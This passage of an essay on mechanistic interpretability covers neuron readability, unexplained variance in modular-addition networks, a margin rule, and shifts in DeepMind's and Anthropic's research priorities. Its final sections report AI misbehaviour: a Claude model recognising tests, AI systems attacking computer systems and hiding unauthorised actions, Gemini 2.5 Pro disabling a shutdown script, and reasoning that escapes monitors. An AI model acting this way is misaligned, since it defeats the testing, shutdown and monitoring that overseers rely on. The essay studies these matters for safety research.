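Working with neurons removes the need for error nodes, because the units belong to the original model, but the weak activations and whatever the descriptions fail to predict remain unexplained. Tigges and colleagues call the effect of removing the weak activations modest. In Bushnaq and colleagues' small model, a 2.9% rise would bring the loss to about 2.79, a level the model had passed after using well under 82% of its training compute. A few per cent of loss can therefore represent a lot of learning, though the two models differ too much for an exact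 conversion.

Random text also makes the first test fairly easy. A description such as "Colorado" should separate a passage about Colorado from a random one, but the test may not show whether the neuron also responds to Utah. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) raises the broader issue of which texts researchers test on, recalling that one purpose of the field was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

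The sparsity result came from one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. Goodfire's 7.8% also left out the neurons of an expert that is active on every token. Including them raises the figure to about 18%.

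These numbers are compatible with the claim that individual neurons are readable, but they imply that an account of one prediction could involve hundreds of thousands of such neurons. Somebody would still have to explain how those neurons work together.

Other researchers found support for part of Goodfire's case. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model responded to questions about a password-cracking tool and about who wrote a Gospel. In both cases it made the answer "John" more likely (the tool is called John the Ripper). A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

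Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Part of the evidence is that the decomposition of the 67-million-weight model, which Linsefors helped to develop, used fewer parts in the MLP layers than there were neurons, whereas superposition would suggest more. However, the count may be too low, because the parts recover only 82% of the training compute and the leftover matrices could contain mechanisms that the method missed.

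The news report also quotes researchers who reject the essay's optimism. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of ARC estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, since a neuron can have a clear label while the computation it belongs to remains unexplained, as in ARC's network of 16 neurons.

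## How far should a gap in one part lower confidence in the rest?

How far a gap undermines the rest of an explanation depends on where the gap lies and which claim is being defended. Estimates of how much of a network people understand, such as Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01%, don't measure this.

### Where the gap lies

Some gaps are in a step that the network uses for every answer. In the 2023 modular addition network, the MLP layer forms all the products at frequencies 14, 41 and 42, and for a while nobody could explain how. That gap did not invalidate the rest of the explanation, because Nanda and colleagues had measured the waves on either side of the layer separately, and neither measurement assumed anything about what happens in between.

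| Claim about the 2023 network | Evidence for it | Status without an account of the MLP layer |
|---|---|---|
| The embedding places numbers on circles | Embedding weights | Stands |
| The logits roughly follow a sum of cosines of w(a + b − c) | Logits for all 12,769 pairs | Stands for these pairs |
| The answers pass through ten directions of neuron activity | Ablation of those directions | Stands |
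| The network multiplies waves and does not average them | Two attention heads, at frequencies 35 and 52 | Open at the other three frequencies |
| The formula still holds after someone disables some of the neurons | None | Open |

Yip and colleagues kept the earlier description of such a layer's inputs and outputs and added the missing explanation of how the layer can form the products. The claims that needed revision were about method, such as whether a network uses the Clock or the Pizza algorithm.

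A gap can also lie in one of several parallel paths, such as the key frequencies, each of which adds its own wave to the logits. Someone who had found only frequencies 14, 41 and 42 could have described all three correctly but misjudged the network's margin between right and wrong answers. For 100 + 50, if all frequencies count equally, those three give 37, the right answer, a score of 3 and 45, a wrong answer, a score of 2.80, which is nearly a tie. With all five frequencies, the scores are 5 and 1.40. A missing path therefore doesn't invalidate the account of the known paths, but it does undermine claims about margins, what happens when a known path fails, and what the network does not do.

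The least harmful gap is an unexplained component that researchers have shown not to affect the output. For example, removing the neurons with no dominant frequency from Swaroop's networks hardly changed the accuracy, so an account of how those networks get their answers can leave these neurons out. But the test measured accuracy, so the neurons might still affect margins, and it used only pairs of whole numbers with the rest of the network intact. The 79 poorly described neurons in the 2023 network don't belong in this category, because nobody has tested them separately.

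### What an average can hide

The cosine formula explains 95% of the variance in the 2023 network's logits. This is an average over all pairs and all candidate answers, so the error for any one pair could still be large.

Suppose the other 5% of the variance falls entirely on 1% of the inputs, or about 128 pairs. The squared error on those pairs then averages 0.05/0.01 = 5 times the variance of the whole output, so the typical error is √5, or about 2.2 standard deviations. Guessing the average logit would usually be more accurate on those pairs. The formula would be perfect on the remaining 99%. If the same 5% were spread evenly, the typical error would be 0.22 standard deviations everywhere.

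Even a smaller remainder can change an answer. With five equally strong frequencies, the logits for 100 + 50 have a variance of 2.5 across the 113 candidates, since each cosine contributes ½. If the remainder lowers the logit of 37 by slightly more than 1.8, raises that of 45 by the same amount, and leaves the other 111 alone, the network outputs 45 instead of 37. The squares of the two changes add up to about 6.5, which is 0.057 per logit, or 2.3% of the variance. The remainder could do the same for every pair, making every answer 8 too high, and the formula would still explain almost 98% of the variance.

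The 2023 network does not do this. Researchers know because they ran every pair and checked the answers. They could not have learned it from the 95% alone.

Bushnaq argued that an autoencoder could capture only half of a language model's features, or even a tenth, and still raise the average loss by only a small fraction of a unit. Someone who relied on that average could overlook most of what the model represents.

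### The margin rule

To be sure of one particular answer, an analyst needs to know the largest error that any of its logits could have. Call this error e. The right answer's real logit is at least its explained logit minus e, and a wrong answer's real logit is at most its explained logit plus e. Therefore

real margin ≥ explained margin − 2e

and the answer is safe whenever the explained margin exceeds 2e. The factor of 2 allows for errors in opposite directions, as in the example of 37 and 45. Their explained scores differ by 3.6, so 45 cannot overtake 37 as long as e is below 1.8. An error that raises or lowers all the logits equally does no harm, so the analyst can subtract any such shift before measuring e.

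The rule has to be applied to each input separately because margins differ. In the idealised network that adds a and b modulo 7 with squaring neurons, the right answer leads by 3.5 when a and b are equal and by 0.875 when they are not. If e is 1, the rule guarantees the right answer for the 7 inputs where a equals b, but not for the other 42. The network may still get those 42 right, but the explanation is too imprecise to show it.

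Finding e is the hard part. In a network with 12,769 possible inputs, analysts can compute every logit, but then they know the answers and don't need the rule. A proof can derive e from the weights, but its errors add up and make e many times larger than any real error. For a language model, analysts usually have only the largest error in a sample. If 300 randomly chosen inputs show no error above e, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such inputs would, because if 1% did, a sample of 300 would miss them all only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Errors could still be large on almost 1% of inputs, and the result does not apply to inputs of a different kind.

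### Multiplying the scores of successive steps

If an explanation has five steps and each scores 95%, multiplying the scores gives 0.95⁵, or about 77%, for the whole explanation. This is correct only if each score is the share of inputs on which that step works when given correct results from earlier steps. It also assumes that any failed step makes the final answer wrong and that failures at different steps are independent.

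Suppose the first two assumptions hold but the third does not. The whole explanation then works on 95% of inputs if all five steps fail on the same inputs, and on 75% if no two steps fail on the same input. If later steps can compensate for a mistake, the explanation may work on more inputs than any single step does, as in the network Palumbo and colleagues studied, where mistakes about single neurons rarely changed the answer.

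Fractions of variance need a different calculation, because errors have a size and a direction. Suppose five steps each add an error worth 5% of the variance in the final result:

| How the errors are related | Unexplained variance in the result |
|---|---|
| Independent of each other | 25% |
| All equal and in the same direction | 125% |
| Two pairs cancel and one error remains | 5% |

At 125%, the explanation is worse than a constant guess.

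Modular addition provides examples of both extremes. Even for the 433 best-described neurons of the 2023 network, the formulas leave up to 15% of the variance unexplained, and for the other 79 they leave more. Yet along the ten directions that the output map uses, only 2% to 7% is unexplained. Some of the neurons' error probably cancels or lies in directions that the output map does not use. In the Pizza networks, by contrast, the weak secondary waves have coordinated phases, so their effects add up and make the logits look like those of a Clock.

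Multiplying the published scores for the 2023 network would be wrong because it would count some errors several times. Each score compares a component with a formula in a and b, so it already includes any error from earlier steps. For example, the 95% for the logits already covers the whole route from the inputs. Multiplying it by the 98% for the attention weights and the 85% threshold for the neurons would give 79%.

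Multiplying scores is appropriate when one is a share of what another has kept, as with GPT-J's attention heads and the formulas that replaced them. Testing autoencoders one layer at a time isn't enough to measure the total loss either. Bushnaq notes that studying circuits requires inserting them at several layers at once, which may degrade the model further.

### A verdict of "Validated"

A 2026 framework for judging mechanistic claims gives the modular addition explanation its highest rating, "Validated", within the scope of a toy model. Its page on the explanation, *Case Study*, applies criteria from philosophy of science, neuroscience, pharmacology, measurement theory and interpretability. *Case Study* reports "no unexplained variance" and concludes that the explanation meets every criterion, its one weak point being the lack of evidence from other architectures.

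These statements conflict with the measurements in the 2023 paper, which left 5% of the logits' variance and 79 neurons unexplained. The causal chain in *Case Study* runs from the embedding through attention to the output, but omits the MLP layer, which does most of the multiplying and which Yip and colleagues describe as a black box.

The two assessments partly measure different things. The framework rates how well the evidence supports the claim that the network computes with waves. It counts evidence from the weights, activations, predicted outputs and changes during training, and a high rating is reasonable. Yip and colleagues measure how much computation it takes to check what the layer does on all inputs, and by that standard a table of its outputs explains nothing.

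That difference doesn't justify the whole verdict, because some of the reasons given for it contradict the explanation it endorses. According to *Case Study*, removing one frequency harms only the input pairs that use it. But in the algorithm, every pair uses all the key frequencies. The page also describes accuracy as falling in proportion as a frequency is weakened, so that half strength gives half the benefit. By the cosine formula, accuracy would not fall at all. Every cosine reaches its maximum at the right answer, so weakening or removing one frequency changes only the margin by which that answer scores highest.

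The framework also rules out alternative explanations on the grounds that the weights would not have their wave structure if the network computed differently. But the Pizza algorithm uses the same wave structure and combines the waves in another way. The one weak point concerns whether models such as Pythia use similar representations. The page calls this unknown, although Kantamneni and Tegmark had already reported a helix in Pythia-6.9B in 2025.

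The overview page, *Case Studies*, ranks other circuits by the same criteria. It places the indirect object circuit two levels lower, as "causally suggestive", partly because the circuit's 87% score depends on mean ablation. This ranking is plausible, since small networks allow much stronger evidence. But the overview also treats modular addition as the standard for "fully understood". Researchers who accept that standard could leave out the hardest step of a mechanism and still consider their explanation complete.

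### Recording what each claim depends on

A single verdict also doesn't show which claims would still hold if one piece of evidence failed. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording this explicitly. It starts from a conflict between two papers on networks that multiply permutations. Both had passed peer review, and it took a third paper to show that each was partly right.

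The proposal has three parts. First, researchers would post replications, negative results and criticisms too small for a paper on a shared platform, where others could respond or revise them at any time. Such material already exists but is scattered across forum threads, chat servers and private messages. For example, Nanda's doubts about removing waves from a table of results came up in a podcast interview. Second, experts would turn recurring lessons into guidelines. Third, auditing systems would trace each claim to the assumptions, experiments and other claims it rests on.

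A record that links each claim to its evidence would help show which claims a gap affects. For modular addition, it would link the claim that the logits follow a sum of cosines to the measured logits. It would link the claim that the network multiplies waves to evidence about the attention heads and the MLP layer. After the discovery of the Pizza algorithm, researchers could then have seen that the second claim needed review and the first did not.

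Some of the proposed guidelines, such as running a method on a baseline where it should fail, would have helped in cases that caused trouble. The networks that added modulo 53 later served as such a baseline for the coset explanation.

Lan and colleagues compare their guidelines to reporting standards in biology and to a system that rates the certainty of medical evidence. They warn against using the guidelines as a definitive checklist, because passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. The "Validated" verdict is an example of this. They also admit that the platform would be of little use without many participating researchers. The platform is still a plan, and no results yet show that its audits would catch errors that reviewers miss.

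### How complete does an explanation have to be?

Researchers who want guarantees set the most demanding standard, as do those who want to detect anomalies, where a model reaches a normal-looking answer in an abnormal way. Yip and colleagues argue that an explanation that does not cover how an MLP layer transforms its inputs leaves many numbers free to take any value, so someone could alter the layer's behaviour without contradicting the explanation. They call this "a large attack surface". For example, researchers cannot use a record of what a layer did on past inputs to judge whether its response to a new input is normal.

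Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) takes nearly the opposite position. It announces that the company's interpretability team has given up the goal of complete reverse-engineering and will work directly on problems that matter for the safety of artificial general intelligence. Neel Nanda, first author of the 2023 modular addition paper, co-wrote the post.

The team was disappointed by progress on the ambitious approach, including its own. Autoencoders still have large errors, which show "no signs of going away". When researchers ablate one part of a model, other parts may compensate, which makes the results hard to interpret. Important behaviours now also involve long chains of written reasoning and tool use, which the usual methods handle badly. After working for much of 2024 to reduce autoencoder error, the team still did not know how small the error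 would have to be for any given purpose. It now prefers to measure progress by tasks, such as finding a goal other researchers have hidden in a model.

Google DeepMind also argues that partial understanding has been enough in practice. Its main example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests but had become good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted that direction, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

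This example also shows how a gap can weaken a conclusion. The direction might include concepts related to misbehaviour, so subtracting it could have caused some of the bad behaviour. Google DeepMind doubts this but calls it an important possibility to check. The answer affects whether 8% is a good estimate of how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test, but it does not affect the finding that the model recognised tests.

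In a footnote, the team describes networks as having some clear structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics, which also affects performance. The team is content to "ignore/bound" the heuristics, but ignoring and bounding are very different. Ignoring them is reasonable if a task provides an independent check on the result. Bounding them would require something like the e in the margin rule, which nobody has found for a large model.

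The post calls reverse-engineering one bet among several and does not ask others to stop pursuing it. One reader replied that insisting on near-term usefulness steers people away from major discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories. Another answered that most progress comes from small steps. Cammarata disagrees that complete understanding is out of reach, and thinks most neurons are readable even in models with trillions of weights.

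Anthropic had pursued full decomposition longer than most. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic's team, too, had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team still does basic research, but increasingly describes models at levels of abstraction other than individual components.

Lindsey's reasons differ from Google DeepMind's, placing less weight on the failures of decomposition than on new needs. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, so somebody has to investigate why. Developers also want to catch such behaviour during training and use. Models can increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier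 Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic reached similar priorities from different views of models' written reasoning. Google DeepMind found it surprisingly informative. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, the team read its reasoning and concluded, without having to look inside the network, that the model was confused by conflicting instructions. They added to the prompt that shutdown took precedence, and the model always complied. Anthropic expects written reasoning to become less reliable as a source of evidence, so it wants monitors that inspect activations.

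If Anthropic is right, gaps in those monitors will matter more, because checking a model's written reasoning will catch fewer of the cases the monitors miss. Gaps matter similarly when investigating an incident, since a method that explains most of a model's activity on average may explain very little of it on the single, often unusual, occasion under investigation.
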